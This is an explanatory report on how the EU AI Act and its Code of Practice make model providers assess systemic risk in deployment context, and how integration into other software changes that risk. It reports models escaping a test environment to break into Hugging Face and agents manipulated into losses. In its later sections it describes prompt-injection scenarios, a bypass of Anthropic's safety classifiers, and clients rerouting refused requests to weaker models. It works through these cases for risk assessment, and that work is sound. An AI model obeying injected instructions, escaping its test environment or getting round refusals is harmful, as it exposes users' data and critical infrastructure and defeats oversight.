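# Assessing the systemic risk of general-purpose AI models in their deployment context

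## The law, the companies involved and the steps of a risk assessment

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The most capable ones could contribute to large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or run a campaign of cyberattacks. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, requires the companies that develop such models to assess and reduce these risks. But much of the harm depends on things outside the model: the software around it, the computing power used for each task, and the people who use it.

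Four ways of releasing a language model count as placing it on the market under the guidelines of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The company that trained the model can put it into its own product, such as a chat app. It can sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. It can let a cloud company resell the model to its own customers, alongside servers and storage. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

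The Act has a name for each company along these routes, defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges money. Models "do not constitute AI systems on their own", according to a recital of the Act that the European Commission quotes in its answers to common questions. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, before people can use it, and with them it becomes part of an AI system. The chat app is an AI system. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which are programs that take in information from their surroundings and act on those surroundings, but they are typically AI systems too.

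Suppose a software firm uses the API to build a customer-service assistant and sells it to banks. The firm is a downstream provider because it provides an AI system that integrates a model. A bank that uses the assistant is a deployer. A bank customer who asks the assistant about a lost card is the end user, a term that Article 3 does not define. One company can hold several of these roles. The definition of a downstream provider also covers a company that integrates its own model, so the developer of the chat app is its own downstream provider. Someone who uses the app privately is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional activity.

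How much the provider knows about the model's use depends on the deployment route. It designed the chat app and can usually see how people use it. Through the API, it receives requests but sees little of the software that sends them or of what happens to the answers. When a cloud company resells the model, the provider doesn't deal with the customers directly. Once the weights are public, it learns how people use the model only if they choose to tell it.

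### Systemic risk and the duties of the provider

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for models with systemic risk. Under Article 3, a systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies from the developer to the end user. The definition therefore already includes the deployment context, since a model's reach depends on how many products contain it and how many people use it, which can't be determined from its weights.

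*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). A chip that performs 10^15 of these per second would need about 317 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days.

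The presumption of systemic risk is based only on the compute used for training. It excludes inference compute, the computing power that clients later use to run the model, although this can change what the model achieves. The European Commission can also designate models on broader grounds, and says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on systemic risk doubted that the threshold would last. Their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* page says they wrote for about 5 to 15 providers. It cites estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, and urges the Commission to raise it or add criteria based on capabilities. The Commission can change the threshold, but the Act as amended up to 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

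Providers of models in this class have four duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives in full. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate EU-level systemic risks and their sources. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

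Providers must assess the risks from a model's development, release and use. Most of the use is by clients, the people and companies to which the provider gives access, and by the clients' own customers. Assessing the model alone therefore seems to leave part of the duty unfulfilled, though how far the provider must look into other companies' products is disputed.

Providers of general-purpose models also have to inform their clients. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires them to give companies that intend to integrate a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits. It does not require those companies to tell the provider what they have built. Many open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but models with systemic risk are not, even if their weights are published.

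### Dates and amendments

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission could not yet enforce the rules in the first year, and it said the AI Office would treat companies that had signed the code of practice as acting in good faith even if they did not carry out every commitment at once.

That year ended on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require access to it for that purpose, order corrective measures and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). From the start, politicians pressed the Office to use its powers. In July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging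 Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post.

Just before enforcement began, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. It does not suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe points out, although some headlines called it a delay of the AI Act.

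The EU did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those for law enforcement or border control. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for certain systems and August 2028 for those inside regulated products. The provider of a model must already assess the systemic risk from its use, but many of the companies that build high-risk systems from the model do not yet have to meet the requirements for those systems. According to the National Law Review, the amendment also expanded the powers of the AI Office. The Commission had originally proposed that the Office oversee AI systems built on general-purpose models, which would put the model and the product under the same supervisor.

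### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Article 55 does not explain how to carry out an assessment. Until a European technical standard exists, providers may show compliance by following a code of practice. The only one so far is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which involved over 1,400 participants and three rounds of consultation. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, applies only to models with systemic risk. In this report, "the Code" refers to that chapter from here on.

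The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, but following it does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that they fulfil them.

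Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Meta declined to sign. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list either. Several companies outside the Code publish the weights of their models, the form of release that lets a provider see least of what happens afterwards.

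The signatories have a task force under the AI Office to coordinate how they apply the Code. It first met at the end of January 2026, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*. The AI Office is to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. In September 2026 the Commission's page still presented the July 2025 Code and mentioned no revision.

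### The cycle of assessment

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a company-wide document that sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risk. It then runs a full four-step assessment of each model before putting it on the market.

The provider begins by identifying the risks. It draws up a list of risks that the model might pose to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and works out which of them are systemic. Whatever comes of that exercise, it must also assess four risks that the Code specifies:

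- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model makes it significantly easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident significantly worse.
- Loss of control: humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
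- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

The provider works through a catalogue of possible sources of risk. Some concern the model itself, including its capabilities, such as hacking, and its propensities, such as a tendency to deceive. Most of the others concern the model's context, including the tools and computing power available to it, the degree of human oversight, how the provider releases it, the number of business users and end users, and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse it. The provider then writes scenarios for each risk. In a cyber offence scenario, for example, a criminal group might rent access through the API, connect the model to scanning tools and attack hospital networks.

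The next step is analysis. The provider gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, market analyses and interviews with experts. It also tests the model and maps out how the scenarios could come about. It then uses all of this to estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be. Samwald and colleagues accept different forms of estimate, such as a verbal grade like "moderate" or a range of probabilities set against a range of damage in euros. The analysis continues after release through post-market monitoring, which collects information on how the model behaves and what effects it has in use.

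Third, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must have defined tiers in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities; other measures, such as estimates of the actual risk, are optional. Two models with the same test scores therefore fall in the same capability tier even if one has a thousand vetted users and the other is free for anyone to download. Providers can account for this difference in deployment context only through the optional measures or a safety margin. They must add this margin to allow for what they may have got wrong, including tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability and safeguards that users manage to get around.

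If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the steps from the beginning. The safeguards can be filters on the model's inputs and outputs, training that makes it refuse certain requests, or access for vetted users only. They must suit the way the provider distributes the model. For example, a filter on the provider's own servers has no effect on downloaded copies.

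The provider explains the outcome to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the provider has to explain why the risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also has to explain its "uncertainties and assumptions" about how people would use the model and build it into AI systems.

After the report, the provider runs lighter tests between full assessments at trigger points it chooses, for instance when it opens access to more users or allows more inference compute. It must update the report when something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include access to additional tools, an increase in inference compute and a change in the products that contain the model. For its most capable models, the provider must generally send an update at least every six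 months. When the provider itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version to anyone.

### Why the Code mentions software and computing power

The clearest statement on context is in Recital (b) of the Code's preamble. According to the recital, the chapter applies to models and not to AI systems, but assessment and mitigation should still include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system's architecture, the "other software into which the model may be integrated", and the amount of inference compute available to clients. These are included "because of their importance to the model's effects", for example because they can make safeguards more or less effective.

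The software firm behind the customer-service assistant, for example, may have added a filter that blocks questions about anything but banking, which would make the product safer than the model inside it. Another firm might connect the same model to a program that runs code, let it work for hours and keep the best of a hundred attempts. A test of the model in a plain chat window would describe neither product well, even though both use the same weights.

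Recital (b) does not mention who the users are, but the catalogue of risk sources includes the number of users and the people who might misuse the model. The recital also does not define "reasonably foreseeable". Article 3 of the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but as a departure from the intended purpose of an AI system, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The Code is more explicit in one place about the limits of a provider's knowledge. It requires Signatories to keep a detailed description of how the model is integrated into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

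## How far beyond the model the provider's assessment must reach

While experts were drafting the Code, model providers objected to much of what the drafts asked about the world outside the model. Two industry submissions from 2025 state the objection most plainly. Both are in the lobby register of the Bundestag, the German parliament, and neither names the company or association that wrote it. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* responds to the December 2024 draft and asks for practices that providers can carry out "exclusively at the model layer". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* responds to the March 2025 draft and would reduce the surrounding system to an "optional risk management indicator".

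A provider assessing only the model would test, for example, whether it can find flaws in software. The provider would not have to test what happens when a client connects the model to a network scanner and lets it run overnight.

The register also includes a joint paper by unnamed model providers, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. It shares whole passages with the two submissions, so the three documents probably come from overlapping groups of companies and shouldn't count as independent opinions.

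### The argument for stopping at the model

The submissions argue first that the AI Act already regulates AI systems separately. A company that builds a high-risk system must manage its risks, and knows better than the model's provider what the system is for. If the provider also tests the system, this duplicates work and blurs who is responsible. The submission on the second draft called for the Code to explain how the two assessments fit together. The submission on the third draft accepted that providers could offer tools and good practices to downstream companies, but not that providers should have to conduct, require or report on tests of whole systems.

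It applied the same reasoning to harmful manipulation and asked the drafters to take it off the list of risks that every provider must assess. In its view, manipulative behaviour mostly comes from features that companies add when they build a product, and Article 5 of the Act already bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques.

Providers also said they could not test every future use. A general-purpose model can end up in thousands of products, many of which do not exist when the model is released. The joint position paper adds that lawmakers considered making model providers liable for what happens downstream and decided against it. For models with public weights, it calls a duty to make licensees run tests "impossible to comply with".

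The remaining argument concerns monitoring after release. According to the submission on the second draft, monitoring at the system level raises privacy problems and can conflict with the legal requirements on "highly regulated global customers", which would include banks and hospitals. It proposes that providers only investigate the reports they receive from other companies. The joint paper points out that developers often have no access to business customers' data. It suggests scanning tools that the customers run themselves and warns against a general duty to monitor, which the EU's Digital Services Act rules out for online intermediaries.

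### What the Act's text supports

The claim that the drafts went beyond the Act is hard to reconcile with Article 55, which covers the risks from a model's use. Estimating those risks requires assumptions about the use. Even a test in a plain chat window assumes that the model is used through one. The Act's definition of systemic risk also refers to reach and the value chain, so the joint paper's objection that the second draft "conflates user volume with model-specific risk" applies to the Act as much as to the draft.

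The companies have a better case on responsibility. Article 55 obliges a provider to assess and reduce risk, but does not make it answerable for everything its clients do. The lawmakers' decision against downstream liability fits that reading. A provider does not have to police each client to estimate how likely clients are to connect its model to hacking tools.

The rules for AI systems often don't cover the dangerous cases, so the separate regulation of systems is not a good reason to end the provider's assessment at the model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws, or if its intended use lies in one of eight areas, such as the administration of justice or access to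 education. AI agents don't necessarily meet either condition. A general coding agent that someone uses to attack a power company's network meets neither, and a criminal who builds a private attack tool on the API will not comply with the Act's requirements.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse, whereas the Code requires extensive measures against it. The Act's performance measures are accuracy, consistency and robustness, and a hacking tool could do well on all three.

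Many downstream companies also could not do the testing. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for designing, running and analysing the tests for most systemic risks. Evaluators should have, for instance, a relevant PhD or three years' experience in the field, as well as access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A small software firm normally has none of this. It rents a model with its safeguards in place, so if the model refuses a question about pathogens, the firm still doesn't know what the model could do for someone who got around the refusal. If the provider leaves the assessment of weapons risks to the system level, probably nobody tests for them.

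The industry argument is strongest where the harm depends on one particular use. An employer's recruitment software may discriminate because of how its maker designed it to rank applicants, and the maker is far better placed than the model's provider to discover this. The second draft of the Code listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory must assess. The joint paper asked for its removal, and the final Code does not list it among the specified risks, although providers must still consider non-discrimination when they identify other risks.

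### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

When the industry papers appeared, most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, a year after the duties on models. The 2026 amendment delayed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, describes the delay as a reprieve for the companies that use such systems. According to the European Parliament's timeline in *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the Act will therefore take full effect only in 2028.

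The duties on model providers were not postponed, so they will have applied for 28 months before the first group of high-risk rules takes effect and for three years before the second. For now, the industry's argument fails for high-risk systems even on its own premises, because the assessment that was supposed to complement the provider's is not yet compulsory. A provider that left the assessment of those systems to their makers today would be relying on work that the makers may not have started.

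The argument about manipulation does not depend on the postponed rules, since the ban in Article 5 already applies. The rest of the argument could regain its force, because the amendment delayed the high-risk duties without abolishing them. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time. Once the duties apply, a downstream company that puts its own brand on someone else's system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use will take on the obligations of a provider of that system, as Mills notes. Model providers will then have a firmer basis for relying on others in high-risk areas of use, but the new dates make no difference to the cases of the coding agent and the criminal's private tool.

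### From the second draft to the final Code

*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) was the most demanding version of the code. Its tests were meant to show what a model can do as part of an AI system. A provider planning its own product had to test the model with tools and scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work on a task) similar to the product's. A provider that only licensed its model to others, or only published the weights, had to require licensees, through its licence terms, to test the model in a system like the one they planned. Those tests had to meet the provider's own standard of rigour, with some allowance for the licensee's resources.

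This measure was narrower than the industry's description of it. The submission on the second draft objected to testing for "all existing and future system-level deployment scenarios", but the detailed duties concerned the provider's own plans and each licensee's own plans. The measure still had a serious weakness, because it asked downstream firms to do tests that many of them could not do. Leaving these risks to the system level has the same problem.

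The second draft also required providers to collect information, through contracts or technical means, on how clients integrated and used the model. If providers could not get enough information any other way, their licences had to require clients to share key evidence about systemic risks. One possible target was for half of the licensees to report usable evidence on the highest tiers of risk.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all such numerical targets but kept a commitment to consider the context in which people may use the model. The drafters had received 336 submissions on the previous version by then, so no change can safely be attributed to the papers in the Bundestag's register.

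The final text of the Code, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drops the compulsory tests by licensees and the duty to obtain evidence through licences. The preamble instead recognises that cooperation with licensees and downstream providers is important and "may involve" agreements to share information. Providers must tell downstream companies how to report serious incidents and must monitor the model in any products they run themselves. For monitoring in other companies' products, the Code lists example methods that providers must take into account.

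Three provisions that the industry submissions opposed remained in the Code. The most important is testing for expected use. Evaluations must "match the expected use context", including the tools and scaffolding. Under the Code, providers work out that context from the integrations planned or considered for the model. They also draw on integrations in which similar models are already used, "if such integrations are known to the Signatory" and the provider cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

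Harmful manipulation also remains one of the four specified risks, although the industry had argued that providers could not assess it at the model level. The drafters had used nearly the same criterion to choose their list of risks, but they reached a different conclusion about manipulation. Under the second draft, a risk could be listed only if providers could meaningfully assess it with methods that existed or could reasonably be developed. The drafters accepted that providers might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not reduce it.

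The outcome on near misses is in between. The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The submission on the third draft called for limiting reporting to confirmed incidents, because the Act mentions only those. Under the final text, a provider doesn't have to report each near miss. But it must take near misses into account when it identifies risks, update its Model Report if one seriously undermines the case for the model's safety, and include any related patterns when it reports an actual incident.

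### What a provider has to foresee

The final Code limits the duty in two ways. The phrase "as reasonably foreseeable" in Recital (b), at least in its ordinary legal sense, sets an objective standard based on what a careful provider in the same position would expect, whether or not the provider in question does. The phrases "if such integrations are known to the Signatory" and "insofar as the Signatory is aware" limit the duty to what the provider actually knows.

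An objective standard resolves much of the complaint about testing every future use, because a provider can foresee a kind of use without knowing the client. Suppose a provider is about to release a model, and coding assistants already on sale give similar models a command line. The provider knows about them, so it has to test its model with a command line. Suppose also that a drug company will privately connect the model to laboratory robots. The provider has never heard of this project, but if researchers have published experiments with such set-ups, it can expect that someone will try one, and it can test whether the model becomes more dangerous when it controls equipment. Because each test covers a kind of use, a few tests cover many products.

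When providers review their safety frameworks, they must consider how they expect people to use their models over the next 12 months. The Code sets no period for the tests before release, but a year seems a sensible guide. Uses that nobody could have expected fall outside the provider's duty until they appear, and then they can become grounds for updating the Model Report.

The clauses about actual knowledge are more troubling because, taken alone, they reward a provider for not asking clients what they have built. Such a provider knows of fewer integrations to reproduce in its tests and has less to document. It may also have more time to update its Model Report, since that deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the reason for the update. The deadline for incident reports also depends on what the provider knows. If its model helped cause a serious and irreversible disruption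 of critical infrastructure, the provider generally has two days to report it, counted from when it learns of the model's involvement.

Other parts of the Code counter this. Providers must look beyond their own tests for information about each systemic risk. After release they must monitor the model, and the suggested methods include watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for patterns of use. To find serious incidents, they must review sources such as police and media reports. Their tests must also match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenarios, even if the provider knows of no such person. The safety margin must allow for uncertainty in the assessment, so a provider that knows little about how clients use its model should need a wider margin. This gives the provider a reason to learn more about that use.

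None of these provisions requires a provider to ask its clients what they have built. The methods listed for gathering information are only examples, and most of them yield only public information. A provider could much more easily remain unaware of a tool that a company built for its own staff than of a coding assistant with a million users, especially if it has promised that company confidentiality. The second draft would have made this harder, because it required providers to collect information on model integration, by contract if necessary. Under the final text, much depends on whether the AI Office asks how a provider looked for integrations as well as which ones it found.

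### How other jurisdictions divide the duty

Few other governments have had to decide how far a model provider must look, because few impose binding duties on model providers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) coded the rules in force or under discussion on 30 July 2026 and found that 22% of the 382 relevant provisions were in binding law. The sample includes the EU, France, Germany and 17 other jurisdictions, but not the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading models.

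Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have some provision on assessing large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. Of these provisions, 46% assign the task to a public authority, nearly as many assign it to providers, and only three assign it to deployers. Only the EU and South Korea have binding, economy-wide duties on providers that are in force. The Korean law imposes them on "AI business operators", which include both developers and deployers, so it does not draw the line between model and system where the EU does.

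Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or checking claims about it. More of these apply to deployers (43) than to providers (40) or national authorities (30). Six of the 136 are binding. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about Korea. They write in the abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but they count an article of the Korean law as such a duty in their detailed findings.

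Other governments divide the work differently. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit, but it cannot order changes. Japan sets testing requirements for companies that sell generative AI to the government. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects the financial firms it licenses to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. In the Japanese and Emirati arrangements, the buyer scrutinises its suppliers, whereas the EU asks the model provider to assess how its model is used downstream.

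The survey's figures describe legal texts, not what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an order, even though it isn't binding. The researchers also built their categories partly from the AI Act, which makes the EU's coverage look more complete.

Even so, the survey gives reason to doubt a strict division between model and system. Of the 127 prohibitions it found, 90 forbid a use of AI and only 24 forbid a capability. Schwab and colleagues observe that evaluators can test for a capability before release, while authorities can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. Article 5's ban on manipulative systems therefore can't replace an assessment of what a model would let a manipulator do.

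The other reason is that no jurisdiction requires anyone to combine incident reports. Every reporting duty in the survey covers only what one organisation controls, either a provider's model or a deployer's own deployment. If the same fault caused minor harm in hundreds of products, each company might see only its own small share of it.

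## How integration into other software changes the risk

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Other software supplies the input and determines what happens to the output. For example, a software firm might sell banks a customer-service assistant. In its simplest version, the software sends the model a customer's question about a lost card, along with the firm's standing instructions, and displays the reply. The main danger at this stage is bad advice, but the overall risk grows as the firm connects the assistant to more systems.

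The Code's catalogue of risk sources, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, has thirteen entries on a model's affordances and context. An affordance is something a model's surroundings let it do, such as run code or send email. The catalogue is explicitly open-ended, and it needs to be, because it has no separate entries for credentials, memory or text from strangers, although most agents have all three.

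### What integration adds to a model

Suppose the firm wants the assistant to block lost cards itself. It gives the model a written description of a command that blocks a card. When the model produces the command in the right format, the firm's software runs it and sends the result back to the model, which then produces the next step. This loop can repeat hundreds of times. The catalogue covers this under access to tools, computing power or physical systems, including critical infrastructure. A card-blocking command does only one thing, but a command line can run almost any program on the machine, so a model that could otherwise only describe a cyberattack can try to carry it out.

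Most tools need credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let software act in other systems. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) adapts the formula banks use for credit losses, defining the expected harm from an agent as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can reach. If an agent needs access to one account but has a key to every account at the bank, the probability is unchanged but the blast radius is many times larger. A provider that records only "access to a banking tool" in its assessment leaves out how many accounts the agent can reach.

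Models retain nothing from one conversation to the next unless software saves notes and feeds them back in. Anthropic gave two of its Claude models files for such notes while they played the card game Slay the Spire. The notes improved the performance of the newer model, Claude Fable 5, three times as much as that of Claude Opus 4.8. One card game is weak evidence about dangerous tasks, but a provider can't assume that memory will help its next model as little as it helped the last. Memory also makes mistakes last, because a false note, or one that an attacker planted, can affect every later conversation. The nearest entry in the Code is the ability to learn new tasks adaptively, which it lists as a capability.

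Text from strangers creates a different problem. The model receives the firm's instructions, the customer's question and any documents as text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from material it should only work on. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in something the model will read. For example, a customer might send the bank a complaint letter containing an instruction, in white type on a white background, to email another customer's recent transactions to an outside address. The theft works only if the assistant can open those transactions and send email to any address, so the firm can prevent it by removing either ability.

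The closest entry in the catalogue is "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", but prompt injection often does not remove the guardrails. Emailing a list of transactions is a normal service when the account holder asks for it, so a filter that looks for weapons or malware would not flag the request.

Agents can also fall for open persuasion. Gardhouse and colleagues describe two trials in which Anthropic let Claude run a small vending business. In the first, in 2025, the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them and ended the month with a loss. Anthropic then improved the models and added a second agent as "CEO", and the system did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The trials show that an agent's good results with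 its developer's own staff are a poor guide to how it will do with people who try to exploit it. They don't show how often hidden instructions succeed, because the customers talked to the agent openly and the stakes were trivial.

The catalogue lists interactions with other AI models as a separate source of risk. When one agent passes its output to another, that output can carry hostile instructions. Nagaraj and Lee treat persuasion by a compromised agent as a separate way for the compromise to spread, and conclude that separating the agents' networks may not stop it if the agents can still persuade one another. Another entry, scalability, covers parallel copies of an agent. A firm can run a thousand at once, and because they all have the same weights, a trick that works on one will probably work on the others.

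Less human review makes all of this harder to catch. Anthropic relays a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 changed a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a team over two months by hand. This is a customer's account in a launch announcement, but it illustrates the difficulty, since nobody can review that much work in an afternoon. The Code lists the "level of human oversight" as a source of risk, but when the oversight happens matters as much as how much there is. Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection cannot replace prevention where harm is irreversible, assuming that reviewers cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption holds for an agent that sends payments and logs them afterwards, but not for a bank whose staff must approve each large transfer before it goes out.

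### Which safeguards survive integration

Safeguards can be added in four places. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they are present wherever the model is deployed. A filter on the servers that run the model can check requests and answers. The provider can build protections into its own products, such as asking the user to confirm a payment. The downstream company can add its own protections, such as credentials with limited permissions.

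Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, has safeguards in several of these places. Its filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and stop the main model from answering. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies could do more with the same underlying model, because they received it as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

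In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but the tests included no attempts to evade the safeguards. They also used a setting that blocked flagged requests outright instead of having Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answer them. The results therefore don't show what a user could achieve with the weaker model's answers, which an assessment of the product has to include.

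Classifiers block flagged requests in Anthropic's own apps, through its API and on Amazon's cloud, but the switch to a weaker model works differently on each route. The switch is on by default in Anthropic's apps, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Clients who use the API must add it to their own products, and until they do, a flagged request returns only a refusal. For customers on Amazon's cloud, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* advises treating refusals as "a primary response path" because they are much more frequent than with earlier Claude models.

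The client's software determines what happens after a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API returns a refusal as a normal response with a special code, not as an error, so software that only checks for errors could mistake an empty answer for a finished task. A refusal can also arrive halfway through an answer, and the client should then discard the part it has received. Anthropic limits the automatic switch to another model to a list of permitted Claude models, but a client that writes its own retry could send the refused request to any model, including another company's model with weaker safeguards. The filter then limits what Fable 5 contributes to the product, but the user may still get the harmful answer.

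Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory. This helps against dangerous material that arrives through a tool, but it also lets text the user never typed trigger a block. A saboteur might therefore be able to stall an agent by planting a few alarming sentences on a web page it is likely to visit.

A provider can repair a filter on its own servers for all users at once. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new classifier also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. Anthropic found in testing that weaker models could produce the same results as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report, so the bypass was probably minor. Updates can take longer to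 reach resellers. When Anthropic revised its biology classifier on 6 August, it updated its own services first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow.

The table compares the four places across the four routes to users. "Present" means that the safeguard exists, but a skilled user may still get around it.

| Where the safeguard sits | Provider's own app | API | Cloud reseller | Published weights |
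|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (trained refusals) | Present | Present | Present | Present until someone trains them away |
| API filter (classifiers) | Present | Present, but the client's software handles the refusal | Present if the reseller's service includes it; updates may arrive later | Absent unless the company hosting the copy adds one |
| Provider's own product (automatic switch, confirmation of payments) | Present | Absent unless the client adds an equivalent | Absent unless the client adds an equivalent | Absent unless the user adds an equivalent |
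| Downstream software (narrow credentials, human approval) | Relevant only for other companies' tools connected to the app | Depends on the client | Depends on a client the provider may not know | Depends on the user; an attacker will leave it out |

Downstream safeguards are the hardest for a provider to rely on, but they are often the best defence against prompt injection because they limit what a model can do after an injection succeeds. The Code's examples of safety measures include tools that providers offer other companies to reduce risk. A provider could, for instance, supply a ready-made approval step for payments, but it should include that step in its case for the model's safety only if it knows that clients use it.

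### How a provider builds a risk scenario

Measure 2.2 of the Code requires "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk and leaves their number and level of detail to the provider. It prescribes no method, but a provider can start with the integrations that inform its tests, both those planned for the model and those it knows of for similar models. It can then identify each product's affordances and trace a path from an ordinary or malicious use to large-scale harm.

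Suppose a provider is about to release a model called Larch. It plans to build Larch into its own coding agent and has agreed to let a cloud company resell the model. It also knows that banks use similar models in customer-service assistants, and it has no reason to think they won't use Larch the same way.

The coding agent can read and change files, use a command line and install free software packages from the internet. It has the developer's key to the company's code, and the developer reviews only the finished change. In one possible path to harm, an attacker publishes a useful package with instructions hidden in its manual. The agent reads the manual while fixing a bug and follows the instructions, adding a line to the script that delivers updates to customers. The developer misses the line in a long list of changes. The company then ships the update to several electricity operators,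 and the attacker uses it to enter their networks.

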